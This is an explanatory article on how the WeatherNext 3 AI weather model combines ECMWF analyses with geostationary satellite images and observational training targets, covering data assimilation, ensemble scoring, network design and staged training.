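# How WeatherNext 3 uses raw satellite observations alongside weather analyses

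## Analyses, reanalyses and why AI weather models depend on them

WeatherNext 3 is a global weather model that forecasts with a neural network instead of solving the equations of atmospheric physics. Google DeepMind and Google Research released it on 3 September 2026. It predicts temperature, humidity, wind, rain, cloud, sunlight and tropical cyclones, and it produces a new forecast every hour, whereas global models have usually produced one every six hours. Runs starting at 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC forecast 15 days ahead, and the hourly runs between them forecast 48 hours ahead.

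WeatherNext 3 differs from earlier models mainly in its data. Leading AI weather models had been trained on analyses, which are gridded estimates of the state of the atmosphere made with the help of a physics-based model, and had started each live forecast from one. WeatherNext 3 also takes in hourly images from geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, and it learns to predict satellite-based rain estimates, weather station readings and cyclone records. These observations supplement the analyses. Google's developer guide lists the inputs as live satellite mosaics plus an analysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the intergovernmental organisation that runs one of the leading physics-based forecasting systems.

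WeatherNext 3 still starts from the output of a physics-based model, though Google's publicity can give a different impression. The public announcement, *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026), ends with a phrase about "bypassing traditional modeling constraints", and Google DeepMind's product page, *WeatherNext 3*, promotes the model as one that "draws directly from raw satellite imagery". That is a fair description of the new input, but not of the whole system.

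Google's pages also give slightly different release dates. Google's *Release notes* (2026) date version 3.0 to 31 August, a few days before the announcement. The technical paper, *WeatherNext 3* (2026) by Stephan Rasp and colleagues, is dated 3 September. The abstract on Google DeepMind's listing of the paper is worded differently, but it makes much the same claims and includes no later results.

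### From observations to an analysis

Any forecast model, whether physics-based or a neural network, needs the current state of the atmosphere everywhere as its starting point. Instruments alone can't supply this, because weather stations cluster on land, large stretches of ocean have almost none, and every reading has some error. There are also far fewer observations than variables to estimate. Isaksen (2013), in lecture slides on ECMWF's system, counted 11 to 13 million observations, used twice a day to correct the 80 million variables that defined the model's atmosphere, or roughly one observation for every six or seven variables.

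The volume of observations has grown a great deal since then. Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues report in *From space to forecast* (2026) that ECMWF now receives around 800 million observations a day and, after quality control, makes about 60 million of them available to its forecasting system. The problem remains, though, because the observations are still concentrated in some places and missing from others.

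What fills the gaps is a forecast. ECMWF already has a good idea of the present state of the atmosphere, because it made a forecast a few hours ago, and that forecast carried forward everything that earlier observations had contributed. Data assimilation is the procedure that combines this short forecast with the new observations, and its result is the analysis. At ECMWF it runs in roughly this order:

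1. The physics-based model runs forward from the previous analysis. This short forecast is the first guess.
2. Quality control throws out duplicate reports, ships whose positions make no sense, and readings too far from the first guess to be believable.
3. For each remaining observation, the system computes what the instrument would have measured if the first guess were exactly right, at the time of the measurement. The difference between the real and the computed value shows how far off the first guess is.
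4. The system adjusts the starting point of the short forecast, again and again, until the forecast runs as close to the observations as their errors and its own errors justify.
5. The adjusted state becomes the analysis. The next forecast starts from it, and so does the next first guess.

The errors mentioned in the fourth step largely determine the analysis, as an example with a single temperature shows. Suppose the first guess is 18 degrees with a typical error *b* of 1 degree, and a thermometer reads 20 degrees with a typical error *o* of 2 degrees. The thermometer's error is this large because a single reading can be a poor guide to the air over a whole grid cell. The best combination moves the first guess towards the reading by the fraction *b*² / (*b*² + *o*²), which here is one fifth, so the analysis is 18.4 degrees. If the thermometer had the smaller typical error, the analysis would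 be closer to 20 degrees than to 18.

ECMWF's method, four-dimensional variational assimilation or 4D-Var, does this for millions of values together. It is four-dimensional because it fits a stretch of time as well as the three dimensions of space. According to Isaksen (2016), the system searched for the 12-hour forecast that best took account of all the observations in a dynamically consistent way. Because of this consistency, correcting the temperature in one place also corrects the wind and pressure around it, as the physics requires. According to its *Fact sheet* on data assimilation, ECMWF introduced the method in 1997, and it dramatically improved forecasts.

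Satellite data need an extra calculation in the third step, because satellites measure radiation and many different atmospheres could produce the same radiation. ECMWF uses an "observation operator" to calculate the radiation that the model's atmosphere would send up to the satellite, rather than trying to convert each measurement into a temperature. The assimilation then compares the calculated radiation with what the satellite measured.

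WeatherNext 3 relies on the hour-zero state of HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, as its analysis. ECMWF usually checks its own forecasts against a slightly different product, which has one more processing step that mostly affects surface temperature. The difference is small, but it affects comparisons between models when the groups scoring them use different products as "the analysis".

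### Reanalysis, and why it suited machine learning

ECMWF keeps changing the system that makes its live analyses. It switched to a new version on 12 May 2026, and Google extended the training data of its production model to the end of June to include examples from that version. ECMWF also adds data from new instruments. ESA's *Assimilating EarthCARE into numerical weather prediction* (2026) reports that ECMWF has begun to use a space-borne cloud radar in its daily forecasts, the first time any global system has done so. By late November, data from a satellite launched in August 2025 were already improving forecasts, according to ECMWF's *Early exploitation of EUMETSAT’s Metop-D satellite* (2026). These changes improve daily forecasts, but they also mean that an archive of live analyses mixes changes in the weather with changes in the method.

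A reanalysis avoids most of that. ECMWF runs one fixed version of its assimilation system over decades of stored observations. Most AI weather models are trained on its ERA5 reanalysis, whose successor, ERA6, is now in production. The method stays fixed, but the observations become denser over the years, especially after the modern satellite era began around 1979, so ERA5 uses far fewer observations for a day in 1960 than for a day in 2020.

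Reanalyses were very useful to machine learning because a neural network needs many pairs of examples to learn forecasting, each showing the atmosphere at one moment and again six hours later. Training adjusts the network to reduce its error in predicting the second state from the first. Raw observations are hard to use this way because stations open and close, satellites stop working and their replacements carry different sensors, and nobody measures the wind five kilometres up over much of the ocean.

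ERA5 has a value for every variable in every grid cell at every hour. The usual 0.25-degree grid has about a million points at each level of the atmosphere, and forty years at six-hour steps give about 58,000 complete states to learn from. The variables are also the ones forecasters want, such as temperature and wind, rather than radiation in an infrared channel. Data assimilation has in effect done the hardest part of the job before training begins. Modigliani and colleagues likewise attribute the value of reanalyses for AI to their consistent picture of past weather, and describe the models trained on ERA5 as highly successful.

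An AI model of this kind does not use the physics equations to make a forecast, but it was trained on data produced by a physics-based model. The common contrast between AI and physics-based forecasting is therefore somewhat misleading.

### Learning from one, starting from the other

AI weather models use data in two separate ways. A model is trained once on a long archive, before anyone uses it, and then needs a fresh estimate of the current weather each time it makes a live forecast. The ERA5 reanalysis cannot supply that estimate, because ECMWF publishes it days after the weather it describes. Earlier models were therefore typically trained mainly on ERA5 and started their live forecasts from an operational analysis, such as the one HRES starts from.

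WindBorne Systems, for example, first trained its WeatherMesh-3 model on ERA5 data from 1979 onwards. It then trained the model further on operational analyses, because these differ slightly from ERA5 and the model would have to start from them in live use. Kim and Du's paper *WeatherMesh-3* describes a design that blends several real-time analyses into one starting point for live forecasts, without using any reanalysis.

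Coverage of WeatherNext 3 has not always distinguished analyses from reanalyses. The opening of Ars Technica's *Update to Google’s AI weather model improves forecast accuracy* (2026) goes from the shorter lag before a new forecast straight to an explanation of reanalysis, although that lag applies to the live analysis. Google's caption for its diagram of the system adds to the confusion by describing the satellite images as entering alongside "traditional historical analysis", although the analysis used in a live forecast is a few hours old.

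A model can pick up biases in an analysis during training and again at the start of each forecast. Delays in producing an analysis harm only live forecasts, because a state from 1998 is just as useful for training even if it took years to produce.

### Biases, age and unused satellite data

Rasp and colleagues object to models that learn and start forecasts exclusively from analyses. Such models inherit any biases in the analysis, and they cannot use observations that are newer than the analysis or left out of it.

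Rain is probably the clearest case of bias. Isaksen listed surface pressure, temperature, wind, humidity and ozone as the variables that ECMWF's assimilation adjusted, but not rain. The rain totals in the HRES data come from the physics-based model's forecast, which adds up rain from zero in each run. To give WeatherNext 3 a total for hour zero during training, Google had to use the forecast that had started six hours earlier. The physics-based model cannot follow individual clouds, so it approximates them, and an AI model trained to treat its rain totals as truth learns to reproduce its errors.

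For surface temperature, the problem is more that the grid is coarse. A grid cell 25 kilometres across may contain a valley floor, a ridge and a stretch of coast, but the analysis gives only one temperature for the whole cell. A network trained on that value can predict it perfectly and still be wrong by several degrees for a town in the valley.

These biases are a separate problem from delay, although Google links the two in its announcement, writing that the six-hour lag of physics-based models can lead to biases for rain and surface temperature. A late analysis makes the forecast stale, which matters most when the weather is changing fast. But the analysis would still have approximate clouds and a coarse grid even if it arrived instantly. Fresh satellite images can help with staleness. The more direct remedy for the biases is to train on something other than the analysis, which is why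 WeatherNext 3's targets include rain estimates and station readings.

Analyses are already hours old when they become available because the observations have to come in from around the world and then the assimilation has to run. According to Isaksen, the assimilation took as much computing power as the ten-day forecast that followed. The raw inputs that WeatherNext 3 takes from ECMWF become available about six hours after their timestamps, whereas satellite images come in much sooner.

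The remaining complaint is that images from geostationary satellites reach the analysis only in part and indirectly. Meteorologists track a cloud or a patch of water vapour from one image to the next to work out how fast the air is moving, then feed that wind into the assimilation in place of the image. This loses most of what the image contained, such as the shape and texture of the cloud.

ECMWF was already using the radiation measured by geostationary satellites directly more than twenty years ago. In slides from March, Thepaut (2003) described the assimilation of such measurements from the European satellite Meteosat-7 and an extension to the American GOES satellites with similar impact. The measurements came from clear skies, which is an important restriction because forecasters mostly need information about clouds to predict rain.

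ECMWF has worked on that restriction for years. Its "all-sky" approach uses satellite measurements from cloudy and rainy areas, which forecasters used to discard, and Modigliani and colleagues call it one of the key reasons why satellites now contribute so much to forecast skill. This is good evidence that physics-based systems don't waste their satellite data, but it answers the complaint about geostationary images less well, because the success has come mainly with microwave instruments and WeatherNext 3 uses visible and infrared images. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on satellite observations, now some years old, lists all-sky use of infrared measurements as a subject of research. Modigliani and colleagues include visible observations among the new capabilities that broaden what ECMWF can test.

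The gap between the 800 million observations received and the 60 million made available is weak evidence of waste, because a great many near-identical measurements may add very little. ECMWF judges a type of observation by comparing forecasts made with and without it. The gap also doesn't show how much of the loss falls on geostationary images. The criticism of "partial use" seems fair for those images, but not for satellite data in general. Satellites already contribute more to ECMWF's forecasts than any other kind of observation, so WeatherNext 3 benefits from them through the analysis before it takes in any images directly.

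### Ensembles and how to score them

Even a good analysis is slightly wrong, and small errors in the starting point grow as a forecast runs. Forecasters therefore make an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same period whose differences show how uncertain the forecast is. Since 2010 ECMWF has run several data assimilations in parallel, each with slightly altered observations and a slightly altered model, to help set the starting points for its physics-based ensemble, ENS. WeatherNext 3 feeds random noise into its network to produce 64 different forecasts, called members. If 48 of the 64 members have more than 1 mm of rain at some place, the forecast probability of more than 1 mm there is 75%.

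Scoring an ensemble is less obvious than scoring a single forecast. The measure that matters most for WeatherNext 3 is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = (average distance between the members and the observation) − ½ × (average distance between the members themselves)

If an ensemble has two members, 19 and 23 degrees, and the observed temperature is 20, the members miss by 1 and 3 degrees, an average of 2. The second term is half the average distance between members when each member is paired with every member, including itself. The four distances are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2, so the second term is 1. The CRPS is 2 − 1 = 1 degree. Lower is better, and the score has the same units as the quantity being forecast.

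The second term keeps the score from treating spread that reflects real uncertainty simply as error. Wider spread alone does not improve the score, because widely scattered members also lie further from the observation. Members at 19 and 21 degrees would have scored 0.5, since they bracket the observed 20 more tightly. Two members that both predicted 23 would have scored 3, the full size of their error. With a single forecast, the second term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error.

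The "fair" CRPS is a variant that leaves out the pairing of each member with itself. It estimates the score an ensemble of unlimited size would get. For very small ensembles, it can differ a lot from the ordinary version. In the example above, the average distance between members rises to 4 and the score falls to 0. With around 50 members, the two versions nearly agree. Google's researchers mostly use the ordinary version to score WeatherNext 3, partly because it reflects the forecasts that users would get.

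The Brier score evaluates forecasts of yes-or-no events. It is the mean squared error of the forecast probability. Suppose the forecast gives a 75% chance of more than 1 mm of rain. If that much rain falls, the score is (0.75 − 1)², or about 0.06. If it doesn't, the score is 0.75², or about 0.56. A single score means very little, because a 75% forecast should be wrong a quarter of the time, so forecasters average the score over many places and dates.

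The CRPS is the Brier score added up over every possible threshold. In the temperature example, the two-member ensemble gives a 50% chance that the temperature is at or below any threshold between 19 and 23 degrees, so its Brier score at each of those thresholds is 0.25 whatever the outcome. At all other thresholds the ensemble is certain and correct, so its score is 0. Adding up 0.25 over the four degrees again gives a CRPS of 1.

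## Satellite images as an input: what enters the model and how it is trained

WeatherNext 3 receives its satellite data as an hourly mosaic of nearly the whole globe. Google assembles the mosaic from the live feeds of the American GOES-18 and GOES-19, the European Meteosat-9 and Meteosat-11, and the Japanese Himawari-8 and Himawari-9. The grid spacing is 0.1 degrees, or about 11 kilometres at the equator. Each grid point has 11 values, one for each channel (band of wavelengths).

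Google calls this input "raw", but it has had some processing. *PARDIG* (Shalev, Rasp and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Google's own rain estimate, describes the mosaic as a merger of calibrated images, and Google also resamples every channel to the common grid. The images are still much rawer than anything in an analysis, because nobody has converted the radiation into temperatures or winds, or weighed it against a physics-based first guess.

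### What the channels show

A channel's measurements depend on where radiation of that wavelength comes from. At 11.2 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), air is nearly transparent, so the satellite measures heat from the ground or, under a cloudy sky, from the cloud top. High cloud tops are cold, so this channel is a good guide to how tall a storm has grown. At 6.2 micrometres, water vapour absorbs so strongly that almost no radiation from the ground reaches the satellite, and the measurement depends on the moisture and temperature several kilometres up.

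| Wavelength (micrometres) | What it mostly shows |
|---|---|
| 0.64 | Sunlight reflected by cloud, snow and ground |
| 0.86 | Reflected sunlight, with vegetation bright and water dark |
| 1.61 | Reflected sunlight, with snow and ice cloud darker than droplet cloud |
| 3.83 | Heat, plus reflected sunlight by day; useful for fog and low cloud at night |
| 6.20 and 7.33 | Water vapour, high up and somewhat lower down |
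| 8.59 | Heat; helps to separate ice cloud from droplet cloud |
| 9.62 | Ozone |
| 11.20 and 12.40 | Temperature of the ground or cloud top |
| 13.30 | Air temperature and cloud height, through absorption by carbon dioxide |

The *GOES-East* image viewer run by NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, labels the equivalent GOES bands in much the same way, including "veggie" for the one near 0.86 micrometres. Several channels are more useful in combination than alone. For example, the small difference between the readings at 11.2 and 12.4 micrometres can reveal thin high cloud or moist air near the ground. Forecasters have rules for such combinations, but Google gives the network all 11 values and relies on training to find the useful ones.

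The images have gaps that training can't fill. The first three channels are dark at night. None of the 11 channels measures wind or rain directly, and thick cloud hides what is beneath it. Microwave instruments can measure through cloud, but they are on satellites in lower orbits, and WeatherNext 3 gets their measurements only through the analysis. Google's near-real-time rain estimate also leaves out microwave measurements, and Shalev and colleagues write that adding them in real time would take more infrastructure work.

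Geostationary satellites also have a poor view of high latitudes because they orbit above the equator. At 60 degrees north, even a satellite on the same meridian is only about 22 degrees above the horizon, so its pixels are stretched and its line of sight passes through more air. Near the poles, it is below the horizon. *Global Mosaic of Geostationary Satellite Imagery* describes a comparable NOAA mosaic with valid data up to 71 degrees north and south, which leaves out about 5% of the Earth's surface. NOAA's product page of the same name gives a limit of 60 degrees, which leaves out about 13%. Google's mosaic must have a similar gap, since it relies on the same kinds of satellites, and the analysis has to supply nearly all the information there. Google had good reasons to build its own mosaic, because NOAA's has four channels and a delay of two to three hours, while Google's is ready in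 about one hour.

### Ten years of images, now public as SatWeave

The archive of mosaics begins in 2016 and spans several generations of satellites, so the same channel can differ in quality or source from year to year, a problem that reanalysis avoids. For example, NOAA's viewer lists approximate counterparts on the older GOES-13 satellite for the red visible, shortwave infrared and upper water vapour bands, but none for the vegetation or snow-and-ice bands. The choice of 11 channels probably comes from Meteosat. Meteosat-9 and Meteosat-11 carry 11 channels at nearly these wavelengths, plus a broad visible one, while the current GOES and Himawari imagers have 16.

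Google released the mosaic on 13 November 2026 under the name SatWeave, together with its rain estimate, PARDIG. PARDIG goes back to 1999 and SatWeave covers only about a decade, though Google DeepMind's *PARDIG & SatWeave* (2026) describes both as "multi-decade" datasets. The public version of SatWeave has 17 channels on the same 0.1-degree grid, every 30 minutes up to 2025 and hourly from 2026. Outside researchers have more channels than WeatherNext 3 uses and, for the earlier years, twice as many images.

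The *WeatherNext 3* paper reports no version of the model trained without the images. The release therefore matters for judging the model, because anyone with enough computing power and access to analyses can now train another network with and without the images and compare the results.

An earlier Google model, Global MetNet, provides partial evidence of how much satellite images improve rain forecasts. Agrawal, Hassen and colleagues (2025) presented the model, which forecasts rain up to 12 hours ahead from geostationary images and HRES data, in *An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting*. WeatherNext 3's mosaic follows their method. To test the value of the images, they trained a second version on HRES data alone and scored both over a year with the critical success index, the number of correct rain forecasts divided by the number of occasions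 when rain was forecast, fell, or both. The version with images scored better across the lead times and rain rates they show, although its advantage for light rain had narrowed by hour 12.

This is decent evidence that the images add something to physics-based data, and that for rain the benefit fades within a day. The test isn't clean, because Global MetNet also learned from ground radar and a second rain product, while the comparison model learned only from a space-borne radar. Part of the benefit must also come from the images being newer than the HRES data, rather than from the different kind of information they contain.

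### The full list of inputs

A live forecast by WeatherNext 3 starts from these inputs:

- Two HRES frames six hours apart. Each has temperature, humidity, the height of pressure surfaces and three components of wind at 13 levels, on a 0.25-degree grid. Each also has 12 fields without levels, on both the 0.25-degree and the 0.1-degree grid: temperature and dewpoint at two metres, wind at 10 and 100 metres, sea-level pressure, sea surface temperature and four measures of cloud cover.
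- The 12 most recent satellite mosaics, one per hour.
- Quantities that Google can look up or compute for any date: the time of year, the local time of day, the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere, the height of the surface, and a map of land and sea.

The station output also needs the elevation of each place and whether it is on land or at sea.

The twelve satellite mosaics on the 0.1-degree grid contain about 860 million values, compared with roughly 340 million in the two HRES frames. These counts are a poor measure of information because neighbouring pixels are very similar, as are images from successive hours. The HRES frames also contain wind and temperature at every level, already made consistent with each other and with many other kinds of observations.

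Google trained WeatherNext 3 on ERA5 data for 1959 to 2015 and HRES data from 2016 onwards. The ERA5 data used for WeatherNext 2 started in 1979. The added analyses are based on fewer observations, but they give the network 20 more years of weather to learn from.

### Physics-based forecasts between the analyses

ECMWF produces its global analysis every six hours, but WeatherNext 3 starts a forecast every hour. For the hours in between, Google uses the most recent HRES forecast, one to five hours ahead, in place of an analysis. Rasp and colleagues call the resulting hourly series HRES-fc0-5, for forecast hours 0 to 5.

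For example, when the model runs at 14 UTC, the newest mosaic is from 13 UTC and the newest available HRES analysis is from 06 UTC. The model takes the two-hour HRES forecast from that analysis, valid at 08 UTC, and adds the images from 08 to 13 UTC. The other HRES frame is the two-hour forecast from the 00 UTC run, valid at 02 UTC. The model's own forecast is nominally initialized at 08 UTC.

Of the 24 forecasts each day, only the four with nominal initialization at 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC start from true analyses. The other 20 start from the physics-based model's own forecasts of up to five hours, including their errors. The hourly schedule therefore relies on the physics-based model slightly more than the six-hourly one does. The hourly runs are worthwhile because each has newer satellite images.

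Google's developer guide is a little misleading here. It lists the training data as "ERA5 / HRES-fc0", which would mean only hour-zero states. It also describes the model as having "live satellite assimilation", but Google does not run a separate assimilation to combine the images with the HRES frames.

The phrase is still partly accurate. In the 14 UTC example, the model first predicts the six hours from 09 to 14 UTC. Nearly all of that period is already in the past, and the images cover it up to 13 UTC. If HRES has a line of storms in the wrong place at 08 UTC, the images show where the clouds actually went, and the network's first forecast step can correct for the error. This is close to what assimilation does, except that the network learns the correction in training, without anyone specifying the errors of the two sources.

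The short HRES forecasts are also training targets. WeatherNext 3 predicts all its single-level variables, and a few at higher levels, at hourly intervals. For the years from 2016, the targets for the hours between analyses come from HRES forecasts. The target follows one physics-based forecast for five hours, then jumps to a new analysis at the sixth. A network trained to reproduce this series learns some quirks of the physics-based model that have nothing to do with the weather.

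### One step through the network

WeatherNext 3 moves forward six hours at a time. Write W₀ for everything known about the weather in the latest six-hour window, W₋₁ for the window before it, and W₁, W₂ and so on for the windows to come. A 15-day forecast has 60 of these, and the model treats the probability of the whole sequence as a product:

p(W₁, …, W₆₀ | W₋₁, W₀) = p(W₁ | W₋₁, W₀) × p(W₂ | W₀, W₁) × … × p(W₆₀ | W₅₈, W₅₉)

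Each factor is the probability of one window given the two before it, and the same network handles all 60. Two windows are better than one because a single snapshot does not show whether a low is deepening or filling, or which way a cloud is moving. The formula assumes that older windows add no more information, which is only approximately true of the atmosphere but keeps the inputs to a manageable size.

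The model predicts all the hours in a window together, so the temperatures one hour and two hours ahead are separate outputs of the same calculation. WeatherNext 2 needed a second network to fill in the hours between its six-hourly outputs.

The calculation starts with two encoders, one for each grid. The 0.25-degree encoder takes all the gridded variables, including a coarser copy of the satellite images, and the 0.1-degree encoder takes only the single-level fields and the full mosaic. Each encoder turns the values at every grid point into a list of 1,024 numbers, then passes these lists to a mesh that covers the sphere.

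The mesh starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, and each round of refinement splits every triangle into four. After six rounds it has 40,962 corners, or nodes, about 110 kilometres apart. They are spread almost evenly over the globe, unlike the points of a latitude-longitude grid, which crowd together near the poles. The mesh also lets the model combine data of different resolutions by adding the contributions of the two grids at each node.

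The mesh is far coarser than the images. On average, about 160 points of the 0.1-degree grid share one node, and everything the network computes about how they interact has to fit into that node's 1,024 numbers. The model retains fine detail by keeping a copy of each encoded grid and using it again at the end. But the detail in that copy stays at its original grid points, so the mesh has to handle movement, such as a small cloud travelling 300 kilometres downwind.

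A transformer with 32 layers then does most of the forecasting. In each layer, every node collects information from nearby nodes, with weights that depend on what those nodes contain. Google's rain model shares this design, and Shalev and colleagues report that each of its layers lets nodes collect information from nodes up to 32 mesh edges away, or about 3,500 kilometres. A few layers can therefore connect any two points on Earth. The transformer in WeatherNext 2 had 24 layers and 768 numbers per node.

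Decoders take the result back to the two grids. Each grid point receives information from the three corners of the mesh triangle around it, and the model adds the copy it had kept. Output heads then turn the sum into forecasts, using a small network applied point by point for gridded variables and a different design for weather stations. The mesh can cause faint hexagonal patterns in individual ensemble members, which are worst in rain and station temperature.

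The calculation described so far would give the same answer every time. To produce an ensemble, the model draws a short list of random numbers for each member at each step and uses it to shift the normalization layers, which keep the network's internal values in a standard range. Each list applies to the whole globe, so the randomness changes the forecast in a coordinated way instead of adding independent errors at millions of grid points.

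This covers the uncertainty that would remain even with a perfect network. To represent uncertainty about the network itself, Google trained two copies from different random starting points and switches off random parts of them during a forecast, a technique known as dropout. Each member gets its own pattern of switched-off parts at each step. During training, the members being compared shared one pattern, so dropout could not create the spread between them. Networks commonly have too little spread in live use because their spread is fitted to their errors on training data, which are smaller than their errors on new weather. The spread added by dropout compensates for this.

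### Why the model forecasts satellite images

The second step takes W₀ and W₁ as inputs, but W₁ lies in the future, so its images don't exist yet. WeatherNext 3 therefore predicts the 11 channels along with everything else and uses those predictions as inputs to the next step. In the 14 UTC example, the first step must predict the mosaics for 14 to 19 UTC.

Real images thus enter only the first two steps. From the third step onwards, every image and atmospheric field in the input is the model's own forecast, so anything the satellites contribute to a ten-day forecast has to be carried forward in those predictions. If the model dropped the satellite channels after the first step, it could still pass on some of their information through temperature, humidity and cloud cover, but it would lose whatever those variables leave out, such as the height and texture of cloud tops. Rasp and colleagues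 predict the images for roughly this reason, so that the information lasts over many steps. Predicting the images might also help by forcing the network to represent how clouds develop, though they report no experiment on this.

The forecast images stay inside the system. Google's list of the variables it offers to users contains no satellite channels.

The model predicts satellite images directly, whereas for most other inputs, such as temperature and wind, it predicts the change since the last frame. Predicting the change is easier for those variables because they often change only modestly in six hours. The paper gives no reason for treating images differently, but clouds can form and disappear within hours and the visible channels go black at sunset, so the last image would often be a bad starting point.

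Feeding predictions back into the model is known to let small errors build up. During development, Google found a few pixels whose values became less and less realistic as the forecast ran. This happened because variables with natural limits drifted past them. Cloud cover, for example, went outside the range from 0 to 1. Google now resets any such value to the nearest limit after every step.

### Missing data

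The training data go back to 1959, but the satellite images start in 2016. For the earlier years, Google fills each satellite channel with its average over the training data. Google rescales every input to an average of zero before it enters the network, so a missing image becomes a field of zeros. Google treats the two rain products the same way for the years before they exist.

The version used in the 2024 test was trained on 65 years of data, through the end of 2023, and 57 of those years had no satellite images. The network therefore learned to forecast from analyses both with and without images. This suggests that WeatherNext 3 could probably still run if the satellite feed failed, with some loss of skill, but the paper reports no test of this.

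WeatherNext 3 feeds its rain estimates back in at each step, along with accumulated quantities such as total sunshine. These inputs are available during training but not at the start of a live forecast, because the satellite-based rain products come out too late and HRES totals are always zero at hour zero. A network always given recent rain data during training would perform badly without it.

Google solves this by hiding these inputs most of the time during training. In 90% of cases they are blanked out completely, as at the first step of a live forecast. Another 2% reproduce the second step, when the model has its own rain forecasts for one window but nothing for the window before. In the remaining 8%, the model gets all of these inputs. The 90% figure applies only to inputs that are missing when a live forecast starts, and so not to the satellite images, which are available from the first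 step.

### Ten stages of training

Training at full resolution from the start would have taken a lot of computation, so Google started at lower resolution and increased it in stages. The table lists the stages in order, with the number of updates in each. An update is one adjustment to the network after a batch of 64 examples.

| Stage | What it trains | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both grids at 1 degree, 12-hour forecast steps | 400,000 |
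| 2 | The same with 6-hour steps | 100,000 |
| 3 | Both grids at 0.25 degrees | 32,000 |
| 4 | New cyclone outputs only | 5,000 |
| 5 | The whole network, including cyclones | 20,000 |
| 6 | The finer grid at 0.1 degrees | 8,000 |
| 7 | Sequences of 2 to 7 forecast steps | 9,000 |
| 8 | Station outputs only | 12,000 |
| 9 | Sequences of 8 steps, with newer data | 1,000 |
| 10 | Station outputs only, with newer data | 4,000 |

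The model trains on satellite images from the first stage, but about 85% of updates happen at 1 degree, where a pixel is about 110 kilometres wide and most of a cloud's shape is lost. Only 34,000 of the 591,000 updates use the 0.1-degree mosaic, and in 16,000 of those Google trains only the station outputs and keeps the rest of the network fixed. Starting at the coarser resolution is a sensible way to save computing, since large weather systems look much the same at both. It is harder to say whether the remaining 18,000 updates are enough for the network to learn from fine cloud detail.

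Stages 7 and 9 train the network to work with its own output. In single-step training the input is always real data, but a live forecast soon has to use the model's earlier predictions as input. In these two stages, the model takes several steps in a row and Google scores all of them. The longest sequence is eight steps, or 48 hours, so the remaining 13 days of a long forecast go beyond the length of any training sequence.

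Google added the newest data only near the end of training. Up to stage 8, it used only data to the end of 2022. It then ran the last two stages several times with different cut-off dates to make separate versions of the model, including one that stopped at the end of 2023 for the 2024 test and one that stopped at 30 June 2026 for production. This avoids repeating the compute-heavy early stages and keeps each version from training on the period used to test it. As a result, the production model's main network was trained on data from ECMWF's new forecasting system only in the 1,000 updates of stage 9, when the updates were several hundred times smaller than at the start. To provide more examples, Google included the experimental data that ECMWF had produced with the new system from 20 January 2026, before switching to it in May.

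### Loss weights and computing cost

Training minimizes a weighted sum of errors, the loss:

loss = sum over all fields of (weight of the field × its average CRPS)

Each training update compares two ensemble members with what happened and scores them with the fair CRPS. The scores are averaged within each field because the fields differ so much in size. A single mosaic has about 71 million values, while an hour of station readings has several thousand. Without averaging, the images would far outweigh the station readings in the total score.

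Each satellite channel has a weight of 0.05, so the 11 channels together have 0.55 on each grid, about the same as the 0.5 for six-hourly temperature at two metres. Google's rain estimate has a weight of 0.75. The field that marks whether a cyclone exists has a weight of 20, but this is less extreme than it looks because cyclones are so rare that the field's average error is tiny.

These weights determine how much an error in a forecast image counts, but not how much the model uses the images it receives, since a real image can affect the forecast of any variable. The modest weight makes sense because no user will see the forecast images.

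Each of the two copies of the network took about 6.7 days to train. Training both used 4.8 chip-years on one generation of Google's AI processors and 8.9 chip-years on a newer one, or about 370 chips running on average. The network was too large for a single chip, so Google divided the mesh into strips of longitude and assigned one to each chip.

Running the model takes much less compute. One ensemble member takes about 6.3 minutes on four chips, so 64 members need about 27 chip-hours, and Google can compute them in parallel. These figures exclude the supercomputer time ECMWF uses to produce the HRES data.

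## Observations as training targets: rain, weather stations and cyclones

Better inputs can't remove the biases that a network learns from its targets. HRES often produces drizzle where none falls, so training on its rain totals rewards a network for forecasting drizzle under the same kinds of cloud. Sharper satellite images would only help the network reproduce this error more exactly.

WeatherNext 3 allows a rough test of how much the training target matters, because the same network makes three rain forecasts from the same inputs. One is trained on HRES totals, one on NASA's IMERG estimate and one on Google's own estimate, PARDIG. Shalev and colleagues compared all three with American ground radar at a lead time of six hours. The CRPS of the PARDIG forecast was about 15% lower than that of the IMERG forecast and 30% lower than that of the HRES one. Some of the gap to HRES may come from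 the weights in the training loss, which are 0.05 for HRES rain, 0.54 for IMERG and 0.75 for PARDIG.

### Two global estimates of rain

Instruments on the ground measure rain in too few places to provide a global training target, so the target has to come mainly from satellites. Only 13.4% of the world's land has enough gauges to meet the World Meteorological Organization's requirements for annual monitoring, according to a study that Shalev and colleagues cite, and the oceans have almost none.

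IMERG relies mostly on microwave radiometers, which measure natural microwave radiation from the atmosphere and the ground. Rain and ice alter that radiation, so it is a more direct sign of rain than the temperature of a cloud top. But each instrument passes over a given place only occasionally. NASA combines measurements from a constellation of them and fills the remaining gaps by morphing, which carries the rain from the nearest overpasses forward or backward in time. It also uses infrared images from geostationary satellites. Brempong, Hassen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Oya*, a paper on an earlier Google rain estimate, that morphing can make the result much less accurate.

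NASA publishes IMERG in three versions. The Early version comes out after about 4 hours, the Late version after 14 hours, and the Final version after three and a half months, with a monthly correction from rain gauges. WeatherNext 3 trains on Final data from June 2000 onward. NASA is moving to a new release, and the Final data currently stop at September 2025, so the last nine months of the production model's training data contain no IMERG.

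PARDIG stands for "Precipitation AI Reanalysis: Densely Inferred GPM". GPM is the Global Precipitation Measurement mission, whose core satellite carries a radar and a microwave radiometer. Brempong and colleagues call the product that combines the two instruments' data the most accurate high-resolution estimate of surface rain available from space. But its coverage is limited, because the satellite measures a strip only about 245 kilometres wide, in spots about 5 kilometres across, and takes two or three days to return to the same place.

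Google fills in the rest with a smaller network related to WeatherNext 3's. In the public near-real-time version, the network takes four hourly HRES frames and eight satellite mosaics from a four-hour window. During training, it estimates the rain rate at the exact places and times of the radar's measurements and is adjusted to match them. Over several years the radar crosses storms of nearly every kind, so the network learns which combinations of cloud and air go with which rain rates and can estimate the rain in storms the radar never crossed. Google runs the trained network for every point on a 0.1-degree grid, every 15 minutes.

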